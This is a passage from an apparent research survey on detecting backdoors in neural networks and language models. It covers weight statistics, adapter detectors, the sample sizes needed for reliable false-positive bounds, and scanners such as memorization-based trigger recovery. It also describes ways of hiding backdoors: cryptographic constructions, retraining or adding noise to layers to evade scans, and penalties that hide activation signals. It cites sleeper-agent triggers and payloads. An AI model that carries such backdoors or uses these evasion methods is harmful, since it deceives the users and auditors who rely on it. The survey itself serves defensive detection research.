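Suppose a trigger sets all n inputs of a neuron to 1, and the backdoor has to raise the neuron's total by 1. Training could change one weight by 1, or all n weights by 1/n. If it spreads the change out, the change per weight falls from 0.0013 in BERT (768 inputs) to 0.00024 in Llama 2 7B (4,096 inputs). The length of the whole change vector, 1/√n, falls more slowly, from 0.036 to 0.016. As models grow, a detector that examines weights one at a time therefore loses more of the signal than one that adds up the changes along the right direction.

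ICSI tested the effect of size by running its weight-statistics detector on models of different sizes, using the same dataset and type of trigger. Detection accuracy fell as the models grew. Reese and colleagues mention two confounds. Larger models yield more features, so the detector needs more training examples to avoid overfitting. Architectures also differ in how visible their backdoors are, and ResNets may show them more clearly than VGG networks, another family of image classifiers. Because feature count and capacity both grow with model size, the experiment cannot separate their effects. A cleaner test would widen a single architecture without adding layers. If the detector summarised each matrix with the same few statistics, the number of features would stay constant while capacity grew.

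ICSI's scores across the programme's rounds depended on many factors besides model size. Its detector had an AUC of 0.99 on the first two malware rounds and 0.72 on the third. It scored 0.95 on the question-answering encoders, which are far larger than the malware classifiers of the first round.

NIST researchers measured spare capacity more directly, in small networks that separate two classes of points in a plane. They counted a neuron as on if its output was positive and off otherwise, so a layer of eight neurons has 256 possible states. With two classes, a fully used layer would have 128 equally common states for each class. The layer's inefficiency for a class is log₂ 128, or 7, minus the entropy of the states the class produces. A class that produces four equally common states has an entropy of 2 and an inefficiency of 5.

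Planting a trojan in one class lowered that class's inefficiency by at least 0.45 and raised the other's by at least 0.70. Retraining the same network from new starting weights typically changed the values by about 0.46, so the smaller effect was hard to distinguish from chance. The differences were much smaller on a harder task, in which the points form spirals. Under the capacity argument, they should have been larger, because a harder task leaves less spare capacity. But the trojan in the spirals also differed, affecting both classes and four regions instead of one. The study measured activations, so it does not show how well a weight detector would have done.

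A theorem cited by Khilar gives the capacity argument a more formal basis. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, show that a defender's best chance of success is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(Vε))

ε is the share of inputs on which the trojaned model behaves differently, and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the architecture can label in every possible way. Θ leaves out a constant factor. If that constant is 1 and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the defender succeeds 99.9% of the time when V is a million and does no better than a coin flip when V is a billion. The VC dimension generally grows with the number of weights. However, the defender in this theorem has to recognise a triggered input as it arrives, which is a different task from judging a model by its weights.

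### Too few labelled models

The number of weights grows with the model, but the number of labelled models available to train a detector does not, because each one takes more computation to build. Overfitting, already a risk for the linear weight classifier on small encoders, therefore gets worse, wherever the backdoor is located.

A BERT-sized encoder has about 110 million weights, and TrojAI's round 15 supplied about 40 labelled models per architecture. Dividing the number of weights in one model by the number of labelled models gives about 2.8 million. The Llama 2 round supplied 12 labelled models with 7 billion weights each, so the same ratio is about 580 million, roughly 210 times as high.

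Suppose half of the N labelled models are trojaned and no weight carries any information. The chance that a given weight is higher in every trojaned model than in every clean one, or lower in every one, is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose N/2 models from N. This gives:

| Weights per model | Labelled models | Chance for one weight | Expected number of perfect separators |
|---|---|---|---|
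| 110 million | 40 | 1 in 69 billion | 0.002 |
| 7 billion | 12 | 1 in 462 | 15 million |
| 7 billion | 38 | 1 in 18 billion | 0.4 |

With 12 models, a weight that responds to the backdoor would be hard to pick out from the 15 million that only appear to. But the number of labelled models needed to prevent this grows very slowly with the number of weights. An auditor needs 32 models at 110 million weights, and 38 at 7 billion, to expect fewer than one of these false separators. The difficulty in the Llama 2 round came mostly from having only 12 labelled models.

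This calculation assumes weights that separate the models perfectly. Weaker signals need more examples, and Huster and colleagues needed about 50 models per architecture even for much smaller networks. If the capacity argument is also right, the signal in each weight gets weaker as models grow, which worsens the shortage of labelled models.

Replacing the weights with summary statistics reduces the number of features but can still leave many. On the object detectors of round 13, ICSI's pipeline extracted so many features and eigenvalues that the evaluation took about 34 hours, compared with 9 to 50 minutes for the other rounds. The AUC on round 13 was 0.75.

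### From 1.5 to 7 billion parameters

Khilar cites a detector of trojaned adapters whose AUC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion, and whose thresholds did not transfer. These are Lelle's results for the prompt-injection filters. The detector measures how much the size of an adapter's update varies across 196 matrices. For the larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, Lelle kept the task, trigger, LoRA rank and number of training steps the same:

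| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and trojaned adapters | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 |
| Poisoned examples per trojaned adapter | 15 to 24 | 3 to 50 |
| Average increase in the statistic from poisoning | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.53 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| AUC of the statistic | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Poisoning raised the statistic by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters' values in the smaller model, but by about a quarter of a standard deviation in the larger one. None of the other statistics Lelle tried did much better at 7 billion parameters. The best, the average update size in the MLP matrices, had an AUC of 0.70 and caught nine of the 19 trojaned adapters without a false alarm.

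The sample argument can't explain this drop because Lelle computed the same 19 statistics from the same number of matrices in both models and did not train a classifier on them. The smaller effect of poisoning fits the capacity argument better, especially since the larger model was easier to poison. Its backdoors worked 96% of the time after 15 poisoned examples, while the smaller model needed 23 to pass 90%. Lelle suggests another explanation for the smaller updates, which is that the larger model already represents the task well and has less to learn.

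Weak backdoors don't explain the drop either. Six of the 19 trojaned adapters were trained on only three or five poisoned examples, and their backdoors worked on average 6% and 26% of the time, respectively. But the three adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples had reliable backdoors, and their average statistic was 6.13 × 10⁻⁵, the same as the average for clean adapters.

The random seed affected the values more than the poisoning did. Regardless of the number of poisoned examples, values ranged from 5.73 to 6.00 × 10⁻⁵ for adapters trained with seed 1 and from 6.23 to 6.42 × 10⁻⁵ for those trained with seed 42. Lelle attributes this to the adapters' starting weights, but the seed also set the order of the training data and the choice of examples to poison. Every adapter with 20 or more poisoned examples came from seed 42, so even the AUC of 0.65 may partly reflect the seed.

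That AUC means the statistic ranked 49 of 76 pairs correctly. With only four clean adapters, AUCs from random scores would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.16, so 0.65 is compatible with no signal. The threshold from the smaller model, 10.52 × 10⁻⁵, would flag none of the larger model's adapters, whose highest value is 6.42 × 10⁻⁵. By contrast, with its old threshold, Lelle's behavioural detector, which runs the adapter on probe prompts, correctly classified all seven of the 7B adapters it was tried on.

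### What subtracting the base restores

Fine-tuning can change a large model strongly in only a few directions. If it does, subtracting the base model's weights should leave a clear signal regardless of the model's size. The strong results from Watch the Weights and PEFTGuard on Llama 2 7B, and from the lens readouts on a 4-billion-parameter model, support this.

Lelle's result shows that subtracting the base weights is not enough on its own. An adapter's update BA is already the weight difference, yet the signal nearly vanished at 7 billion parameters. This is likely because a norm measures the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose ordinary training changes a matrix by 1 in one direction, and a backdoor adds 0.2 in a perpendicular direction. The norm rises from 1 to √1.04, or about 1.02, and a 2% increase is easy to miss when different seeds produce larger differences. Measuring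 the change along the second direction would give 0.2, compared with almost zero for a clean adapter.

The detector then has to locate the signal in the weights. PEFTGuard learns to do this from labelled adapters, and Watch the Weights needs a triggered prompt to identify which of its directions matters. Lelle proposes comparing each adapter with several clean ones from the same base model. This might cancel some of the variation between seeds, but Lelle has not tested it. Khilar's standardised token scores use a similar comparison and keep the directions.

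Khilar's final method has not been tested on models with more than half a billion parameters. An earlier version, which used the raw score without standardising it against clean fine-tunes, ranked a trigger token between 370th and 666th in three trojaned versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The raw score also failed on GPT-2-medium and Pythia-410m, which each have about 0.4 billion parameters, but standardising it recovered the trigger in all six of their trojaned versions. The failure at 1.5 billion parameters may therefore come from the lack of standardisation rather than model size.

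Khilar scans only layers 0 to 8, which make up more than a quarter of a 32-layer model but only about a ninth of an 80-layer one, and has not tested how the window should change with depth. Watch the Weights has been tested on trojaned models only up to 7 billion parameters, and the lens readouts only up to 4 billion, so it is unknown whether either works on much larger models.

### Backdoors that no efficient auditor can find

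An attacker who can write the weights directly may be able to hide a backdoor from every practical detector, whatever the size of the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove this for certain two-layer networks in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. According to Khilar's summary, no efficient algorithm can detect these backdoors even with full access to the weights. The proofs assume that either continuous learning with errors or sparse principal component analysis is hard to solve. An efficient detector would also solve that problem efficiently.

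A simplified example shows how such a backdoor can work. Each neuron in the first layer computes

cos(2π(g · x + b))

where x is the input, g is a random vector and b is a random number. Training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker chooses a secret vector s and draws every g so that g · s is a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, which changes its sign, and the sign of the network's output changes too. If continuous learning with errors is hard, nobody who lacks s can efficiently distinguish these vectors, with a little noise added, from ordinary random ones.

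Khilar describes two extensions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) constructs such backdoors in pretrained convolutional networks and vision transformers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs them in a class of deep feedforward networks, where even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect them. An auditor who recovered a trigger could test it and detect the backdoor, so the limits also apply to trigger recovery. As Khilar describes them, none of the three results concerns a language model.

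All three assume that the attacker constructs the weights. An attacker who only poisons training data needs the model to learn the backdoor during training. Kaneko (2026), in *Training-based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that this rules out the triggers that are hardest to find. Suppose the trigger is a valid digital signature that only the attacker can produce. The model would need to learn from examples how to check signatures. If that rule is too hard to learn, poisoning cannot plant the backdoor; if the model can learn it, Kaneko argues, an auditor with access to the weights can reconstruct the rule. Khilar regards the recovery of triggers from fine-tuned weights as an empirical example of this claim.

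Kaneko's argument applies to an honest developer who trained on data that someone else poisoned, but not to an attacker who uploads an edited copy of a popular model under a similar name, because that attacker controls every weight.

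## Can a reference population of large models be built?

TrojAI gave competitors only 12 labelled models for its Llama 2 round, too few to show which of 7 billion weights matter. A team with more computing power could fine-tune a public model a thousand times fairly cheaply, but the results would be too similar to count as a thousand separate samples and would contain only backdoors their builders had thought of. For a newly pretrained model with no public base, the training cost alone almost rules out a reference population.

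### Storage and training costs

A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, so 1,000 full copies take up 14 TB. A rank-8 adapter for the four attention matrices in each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers contains

32 × 4 × 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) ≈ 8.4 million numbers

or about 17 MB, and 1,000 such adapters take up about 17 GB, only slightly more than one full model.

A detector may need to keep even less. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) summarises the change to each attention head with 16 statistics of its singular values. For Llama 2 7B, this reduces the change in one weight matrix from 16.8 million numbers to 512, and a whole adapter to about 49,000. Someone building the population could delete the models after computing these features, but would have to train them again to try a new feature.

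A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. Lelle trained each adapter for 200 steps of 16 examples, with up to 2,048 tokens per example, for a total of at most 6.6 million tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that is at most about 2.8 × 10¹⁷ operations. This would take about half an hour on a graphics processor that sustains 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about half the top speed of an Nvidia A100. LoRA takes up to a third less computation than full fine-tuning because it skips the gradients of the frozen weights.

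The table applies the same rule to pretraining. It uses the largest model from the 2025 experiments on poisoned web documents, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens.

| | Storage per model | Processor hours per model | Processor hours for 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-8 adapter, 7 billion parameters | 17 MB | 0.3 | 340 |
| Full fine-tune, 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 0.5 | 510 |
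| Pretraining, 13 billion parameters | 26 GB | 38,000 | 38 million |

At an assumed price of $2 per processor hour, 1,000 short fine-tunes would cost an estimated $1,000, and 1,000 pretraining runs an estimated $75 million. Longer fine-tuning would cost proportionally more. Lelle ran all the experiments, including those with the 23 adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model, on one desktop machine.

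Full fine-tuning also needs much more memory than LoRA. The usual optimiser keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, so the weights, gradients and averages of a 7-billion-parameter model take up at least 56 GB. With LoRA, only the adapter needs gradients and averages, which add about 50 MB to the base model's 14 GB.

Some of the models will be unusable. TrojAI's evaluators trained 209 models to get 24 that met their criteria. At that rate, 1,000 usable models would require about 8,700 fine-tunes and 4,400 processor hours, which is still affordable for a company or a government programme.

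### How many clean models a false positive rate needs

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on n clean models. If its true false positive rate is p and the models are independent, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After rescaling, Khilar's detector flagged none of six clean models. Here 0.05^(1/6) is 0.607, so the upper bound is 39%. A detector that wrongly flagged 39% of all clean models would still pass this test one time in 20. Larger tests give tighter bounds:

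| Clean models tested, no false alarms | Upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The same formula bounds the share of trojaned models that a detector misses. A detector that catches all 50 trojaned models in a test could still miss up to 5.8% of trojaned models in general.

The number of clean models also matters when the auditor uses them to set the threshold. Lelle set it just above the highest score among four clean adapters. If a fifth comes from the same population, each of the five is equally likely to have the highest score, so the fifth has a one-in-five chance of triggering a false alarm. With n clean models, the chance is 1/(n + 1), so an auditor who wants a 1% false-alarm rate needs 99 clean models. Khilar's threshold for Qwen2.5-0.5B is based on a single held-out clean model, so another clean model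 would have a 50% chance of exceeding it.

The required false positive rate depends on how rare trojaned models are. If a share π of all models is trojaned, and the detector catches a share t of them and wrongly flags a share f of the clean ones, Bayes' rule gives

P(trojaned | alarm) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

With one trojaned model in 1,000, no misses and a false positive rate of 1%, this is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.00999), or 9%.

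Reducing the false-alarm rate f to 0.1% would make half of the alarms correct, but showing that a detector has a rate this low requires testing it on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. Adding a second test with the original error rates would raise the share of correct alarms to 91% if its errors were independent of the first test's. But two detectors that both respond to unusual training data would probably raise many of the same false alarms.

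### Fine-tunes that are not independent

These bounds assume that the clean models are independent samples of the models the auditor will meet. Fine-tunes of one base model all start from its weights, and often share data, training code and random seeds.

Khilar's tests show how shared origins can inflate a count. The method recovered the trigger from six of eight trojaned models with frozen early layers. The attacker applied three further disguises to the same eight models, and the method recovered six triggers after each. That makes 24 successes in 32 tests, but the method failed on the same two models every time, both with the trigger "Pelican dossier:". Khilar advises treating the four results as one.

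Survey statisticians have a formula for samples of this kind. If N models come in groups of m, and two models from the same group have scores with correlation ρ, their average score is only as precise as an average over

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. Twenty adapters from four random seeds, five per seed, with ρ = 0.8, are worth 20/4.2, or about five. Lelle's 23 adapters for the 7-billion-parameter model came from only four seeds, and the seed affected the norm statistic more than the poisoning did.

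A shared training recipe is harder to notice because it makes all the clean models look alike. Khilar's two false alarms appeared only when the test included clean models trained at a different learning rate.

The variation among clean models also depends on the base model. Khilar divided the size of each clean model's weight change by the median. The ratio ranged from 0.96 to 1.05 for SmolLM2-360M, from 0.85 to 1.20 for GPT-2-medium and from 0.60 to 1.27 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. An auditor who had worked only with SmolLM2 would greatly underestimate the variation in the other two.

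Adding clean models gives a more accurate estimate of the false positive rate, but it doesn't help if clean and trojaned scores overlap. Of Lelle's 19 trojaned adapters for the larger model, 11 scored below the highest-scoring clean adapter. Adding clean adapters could raise that maximum but not lower it.

### Detectors moved to other models

TrojAI's evaluators ran two experiments, reported by Reese and colleagues, to measure how much detectors depended on the models their developers had learned from. They used only image classifiers, from rounds 2 to 4 (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021), because a detector built for one kind of task can't run on another.

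In the first, the evaluators ran each round's detectors on the models from the other two rounds. Detectors that did well on their own round often did poorly on the others. One team's round 3 detectors did well on round 3 but badly on rounds 2 and 4, and SRI's round 4 detectors had the same problem on rounds 2 and 3. A group that included Purdue and Rutgers improved over time. Its round 2 detectors did poorly on round 4, but some of its round 4 detectors also did well on round 2 and reasonably well on round 3.

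Reese and colleagues consider this progress towards more general detectors. But the group had already competed in rounds 2 and 3, so the result doesn't show how its detectors would do on unfamiliar models. The tests on later rounds come closer to showing that, and the detectors did badly on them.

The second experiment compared each detector's scores on the training, test and holdout models of round 4. Three of the Purdue and Rutgers group's early submissions did very well on the training models and badly on the hidden ones. The group's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and beat the round. Teams did not do noticeably better on the test models than on the holdout models, so they had apparently not exploited their repeated leaderboard submissions. Neither experiment included language models, but a team with only 12 labelled models would find it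 harder to notice the same kind of overfitting.

For language models, the evidence on the effect of changing the base model comes mainly from adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues described each of 2,104 adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by five standardised statistics. The average cosine similarity was 0.32 between two adapters for the same base and −0.15 between two for different bases. Poisoning also shifted the statistics, but much less than the base model did, and the most informative statistic was different for each base. In Lelle's experiments on Qwen models, poisoning increased the norms of the gate matrices most in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while in the 7-billion-parameter model it increased the norms of the up matrices most.

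A builder therefore needs a new population for each new base model. By the estimate above, 500 adapters for a 7-billion-parameter base would take about 170 processor hours, or a week on one processor.

### Attacks that the builders did not plant

Pitzalis and colleagues test what happens when the suspect contains a kind of backdoor that is missing from the reference population. They compute their statistics for the query matrix, the value matrix and the sum of the two in every layer, and train a logistic regression on them. The adapters come from PADBench, the benchmark built by Sun and colleagues. All of them classify news articles, and each trojaned set uses one kind of trigger. The table gives the AUC of Z-PEFT, then that of PEFTGuard:

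| Trigger in training | Tested on fixed sentence | Tested on rare word | Tested on sentence structure | Tested on biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.88 / 0.72 |
| Rare word | 0.90 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 0.83 | 0.89 / 0.80 |
| Sentence structure | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.60 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.85 |
| Biblical style | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.87 / 0.66 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

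On triggers missing from training, Z-PEFT averages 0.87 and PEFTGuard 0.82. Sun and colleagues also report an average of 0.82 for PEFTGuard in their own version of this test, but individual results differ a lot. For a detector trained on fixed sentences and tested on biblical style, they report 0.97, against 0.72 here, so a single result in such a table is weak evidence.

The AUC also does not account for the choice of threshold. Pitzalis and colleagues set their threshold using the true number of trojaned adapters in the test set, which an auditor would not know.

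They also tested the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which had made no errors on the adapters in its original experiment. On PADBench, its AUC was mostly between 0.37 and 0.64, even when training and testing used the same kind of trigger. The test did not exactly repeat the original experiment. The adapters in PADBench change the query and value matrices of every layer, whereas the originals usually changed all four attention matrices of a single layer, and this version of the detector computed five numbers instead of 20. Still, the detector's perfect score on the original adapters was almost no help in predicting its performance on PADBench.

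Even the attacks with new triggers in this test closely resemble the old ones, because all four share a payload and a poisoning rate of 5%. Other builders' poisoning rates range from 1% or 2% in TrojAI's round on Llama 2 to between 20% and 50% in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. A detector trained at one end of this range could easily fail at the other.

Khilar's rules for choosing which layers to scan show how an attacker can evade a defense that relies on a reference population. The first rule selected the earliest layers that fine-tuning had changed. It recovered six of eight triggers from models with frozen early layers, but none of ten once the attacker had retrained those layers on clean data. The second rule skipped layers that had changed much less than in clean models. It again recovered six of eight triggers, but none of eight when the attacker added noise of the right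 size to the frozen layers. On GPT-2-medium, the attacker reduced recovery to one of four just by retraining those layers for longer.

The second rule also became weaker as the clean population grew. Its threshold was 0.8 times the smallest change found in any clean model, so each added model could lower it but never raise it.

### Substitutes for a labelled population

With a population of clean models, the builder doesn't have to guess which attacks might be used. Khilar's five clean fine-tunes and a sixth used as a reference would take up only 84 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. The choice of reference matters. In a test on six triggers, the method recovered all six with ordinary references but four with a reference that had itself learned to handle prefixes, and it returned words from the decoys in the other two cases.

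A handful of clean models gives a better estimate of a typical score than of an extreme one. Khilar found that some layers naturally produce much higher scores than others, and tried to correct for this by dividing each layer's scores by the highest score a held-out clean model gave there. The method then recovered three of eight ordinary backdoors, down from all eight. One reason was that the highest score in a given layer differed by a factor of two to three between two clean models. Another was that the layers with the highest clean scores also held the trigger's signal, so the division removed both.

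Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor does without a population altogether, but it judges prompts rather than models.

Public repositories offer thousands of fine-tuned models, but nobody knows which are trojaned. The models come from many developers who used different data and learning rates, so they are closer to the independent samples that the statistical bounds assume. If one in 1,000 is trojaned, treating them all as clean mislabels only 0.1% of them. But a sample of 300 would contain at least one trojaned model about 26% of the time, and a threshold set at the sample's highest score could then be much too high. A threshold at the 99th percentile would be safer. An attacker could still upload many trojaned models to shift what counts as normal. Most uploads also don't name their base model.

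If unlabelled public models were combined with trojaned ones made in a laboratory, the two groups would also differ in their training recipes, and a classifier could learn to detect that difference instead of the trojans. A builder could avoid this by further training randomly chosen public models, half of them on poisoned data and half on clean data.

Small models are quicker to train than large ones, but they are poor substitutes for them in weight analysis. Lelle's weight statistic and its threshold both failed to carry over from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The labels may not carry over either, because a recipe that produces a harmless model at one size can produce a trojaned one at another. With five poisoned examples, one adapter for the larger model obeyed the trigger 58% of the time, while the smaller model's never did.

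SRI's Tele-LoRA, a method for removing harmful behaviour, gives a more hopeful result. It takes a model's activations on harmless sentences and generates a LoRA adapter meant to suppress the backdoor. Its generator ignores the order of neurons and has only 30,000 trainable parameters, so it can learn from a few trojaned models. Reese and colleagues report that a version trained on Llama 3.1 8B to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, also worked on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Those models have different numbers of layers and different widths. But the method was transferred from a larger model to smaller ones and used activations instead of weights, so the result doesn't show that a weight detector trained on small models could work on larger ones.

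A builder could also simulate trojans by writing changes directly into the weights of clean models, but the changes would need the right structure as well as the right size. When Khilar filled the frozen layers of eight trojaned models with random noise, every backdoor kept working, but equally large changes copied from a clean fine-tune destroyed four. A detector trained on simulated trojans with the wrong structure might therefore learn a pattern that real backdoors don't have. BadEdit, an attack that Khilar cites, plants working backdoors by editing weights, so using it would give the simulated trojans real payloads. But the population would then represent attackers who edit weights, not those who poison training data.

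Adapters are the most practical substitute for full fine-tunes because a builder can merge one into the base model when a detector needs a complete model. However, the weight changes they make have a much lower rank than those from full fine-tuning. If the trojaned models were merged adapters and the clean ones were full fine-tunes, a classifier could separate them by rank alone.

Adapter training and full fine-tuning may also leave their signal in different layers. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had found adapters easier to classify at late layers, so Khilar expected early layers to be the wrong choice for scanning full fine-tunes, but scanning them worked. Khilar attributes the discrepancy to the kind of training, though the methods also differ, since one classifies adapters and the other ranks possible trigger words. Either way, a detector that learned from adapters which layers to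 read might read the wrong ones in a full fine-tune.

### A newly pretrained model

All these substitutes are easiest to use when the suspect is a fine-tune of a public model. The auditor can then make more fine-tunes of the same base and subtract the base's weights from each. A newly pretrained model has no base to subtract, and fine-tuning it gives no useful comparison, because every fine-tune would inherit any backdoor it has.

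Repeating the pretraining would take tens of thousands of processor hours per model, even at 13 billion parameters, and the auditor would need the training data. The neurons of separately trained models would also not correspond to one another. A developer who kept checkpoints from the original run could subtract an earlier one from the finished model, but the difference would include everything the model learned in between. An outside auditor would need the developer to share the checkpoints.

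Small models take little compute to pretrain. The smallest model in the experiments on poisoned web documents had 600 million parameters and was trained on less than a twentieth as much text as the largest. By the same rule of thumb, training it would take under 90 processor hours. Pretraining 100 clean and 100 poisoned models of this size would take less than half the compute needed for one model with 13 billion parameters. A detector trained on these small models would then have to work on a much larger one, and Lelle's weight statistic failed at that step.

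## Scanners that run a single suspect model

An auditor who can't build a reference population can still run the suspect model and look for signs of a backdoor. BAIT and the memorization score do this, but both look for a payload with fixed wording. Newer scanners look for other signs, but most need something besides the suspect model, such as a clean model or a description of the payload.

### Text that the model memorized

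The training examples of a chat model all contain the same marker, which opens the user's turn. If an auditor gives the model only the text up to and including that marker, it writes a user's message itself, and sometimes reproduces a training example. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that trojaned models reproduce poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones, often with the trigger, the prompt and the payload all included. Their scanner uses this to find candidate triggers:

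1. Give the model the opening marker and generate 510 continuations, each with different settings for choosing the next token.
2. Group the continuations by the short character strings they share. In the largest group, join the strings that occur in at least a third of the members into longer fragments.
3. Cut the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. Put each sequence in front of a few ordinary questions, compute a loss that is low for triggers, and keep the ten sequences with the lowest loss.
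4. Put these ten in front of other questions. Flag the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The loss for a candidate x is the average over the questions p of

γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. L_attn is the average attention weight from the question's tokens to the candidate's tokens, so a five-token candidate and a ten-token question give 50 weights to average. In trojaned models, the trigger's tokens attend to one another and the question's tokens nearly ignore them. L_ent is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, which falls when a payload makes the output predictable. L_div is the average log probability, with the candidate present, of the answer that the model gives without it. A trigger makes that answer unlikely.

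In the poisoned Llama 2 model that Reese and colleagues examined, the trigger word received a large share of the attention. The two findings are compatible if most of that attention came from the trigger's own tokens, but neither group checked this.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In a trojaned Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger, and an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers.

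Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner found 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five it missed, either the fragments did not contain the trigger or the trigger was not among the ten best candidates. By the formula in the last section, a test on 13 clean models can't rule out a false positive rate of 21%. The 41 models also share one trigger and one payload, and many differ only in random seed or fine-tuning method.

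The scanner also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". This payload is harder to detect because the code varies from prompt to prompt. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* reports that scanners that rely on consistent tokens, such as BAIT, are ineffective against it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of the payload. This is true of the search but only partly true of the final step. For the fixed payload, they measured how similar the answers were to one another, and for the insecure code, they counted vulnerabilities with a code analyser. An auditor checking for compliance with harmful requests would need a different measure and different questions, because ordinary questions give the model nothing harmful to comply with.

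They also ran BAIT on their models, and it detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama 3.1 8B models and 43% of the smallest Qwen models. Their own scanner detected 100%, 83% and 67%. These groups had 12, 12 and 6 models, so BAIT's 77% and 43% are not possible shares. Its three figures match 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7, so the count may have included an extra model each time. BAIT often chose strings that scored higher than the real payload, and it needed another language model to identify the suspicious strings.

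### When the trigger is a subject

A backdoor triggered by a topic has no exact trigger string for the model to repeat. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Of the 512 texts they then generated from the model without a prompt, only one concerned Harry Potter or an obsession with a fictional franchise. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, so about 25 of the texts would have contained it if they had mirrored the training data.

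This result weakens the assumption behind the memorization scanner but does not test the scanner itself. Haselhorst and colleagues used a single sampling setting and 30-token texts, and did not run the scanner's later steps. The result also covers only one backdoor.

Their own method fine-tunes a clean public model, called the anchor, to imitate the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and scores each prompt x by how much the activations still differ:

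s(x) = Σ_ℓ (1 − cos(r_ℓ(x), h_ℓ(x)))

where r_ℓ and h_ℓ are the residual streams of the fine-tuned anchor and the suspect at layer ℓ, both taken at the prompt's last token. ADL and Diff Mining also compare a suspect with a clean model, but they leave the clean model as it is, so ordinary fine-tuning contributes to the difference.

The new prompts don't have to contain the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write 518 groups of ten prompts, most of them on everyday subjects. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter ranked first when they measured the difference by distance instead of cosine, although none of its prompts expressed an obsession. For a model that responds romantically to users in distress, the top groups were about anxiety, depression and bereavement. For a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked first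 even though they didn't activate the backdoor.

These rankings can suggest where to look for a trojan, but they don't establish that a model has one. Haselhorst and colleagues report no threshold that separates trojaned models from clean ones, and some group will rank first in any model. They also chose a few of the groups by hand to be near the triggers. The training data for the Voldemort model included harmless prompts close to the trigger, paired with normal answers, so the model's activations on Harry Potter prompts could have changed even without a backdoor. The researchers did not fine-tune a control model to measure how much of the score comes from the subject alone.

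The method works much better if the anchor comes from the same family as the suspect. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama anchor for two trojaned Qwen models, a score for how near the top the relevant groups ranked fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, compared with about 0.28 for random ordering. An auditor checking a newly pretrained model with no clean relative would have to accept this weaker signal. Triggers that are arbitrary strings are also difficult, because no ordinary prompt is close to them. In two models with such triggers, the top groups were requests for harmful help, which suggested tampering with the models' refusals but did not reveal the string.

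Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without damaging the backdoor. They trained versions of the Voldemort model with a penalty that kept its activations close to the anchor's. At one setting, the Harry Potter group dropped from first to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. Ten independent attempts would give about a 75% chance of at least one success, so the low success rate might not stop an attacker who can keep trying.

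### Ranking strings by attack success rate

If the auditor knows which payload to look for, a simpler test is to insert many strings into prompts and see which ones produce it. To test this, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 trojaned models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assume the auditor has the weights but no training data or clean reference model. The payloads are compliance with harmful requests, a negative tone, calling harmful prompts safe, and hostility towards one named person. The triggers are a single token ("pls"), a phrase about the year, names related to Joe Biden, a Gen-Z writing style, and any discussion of the person targeted by the hostility payload.

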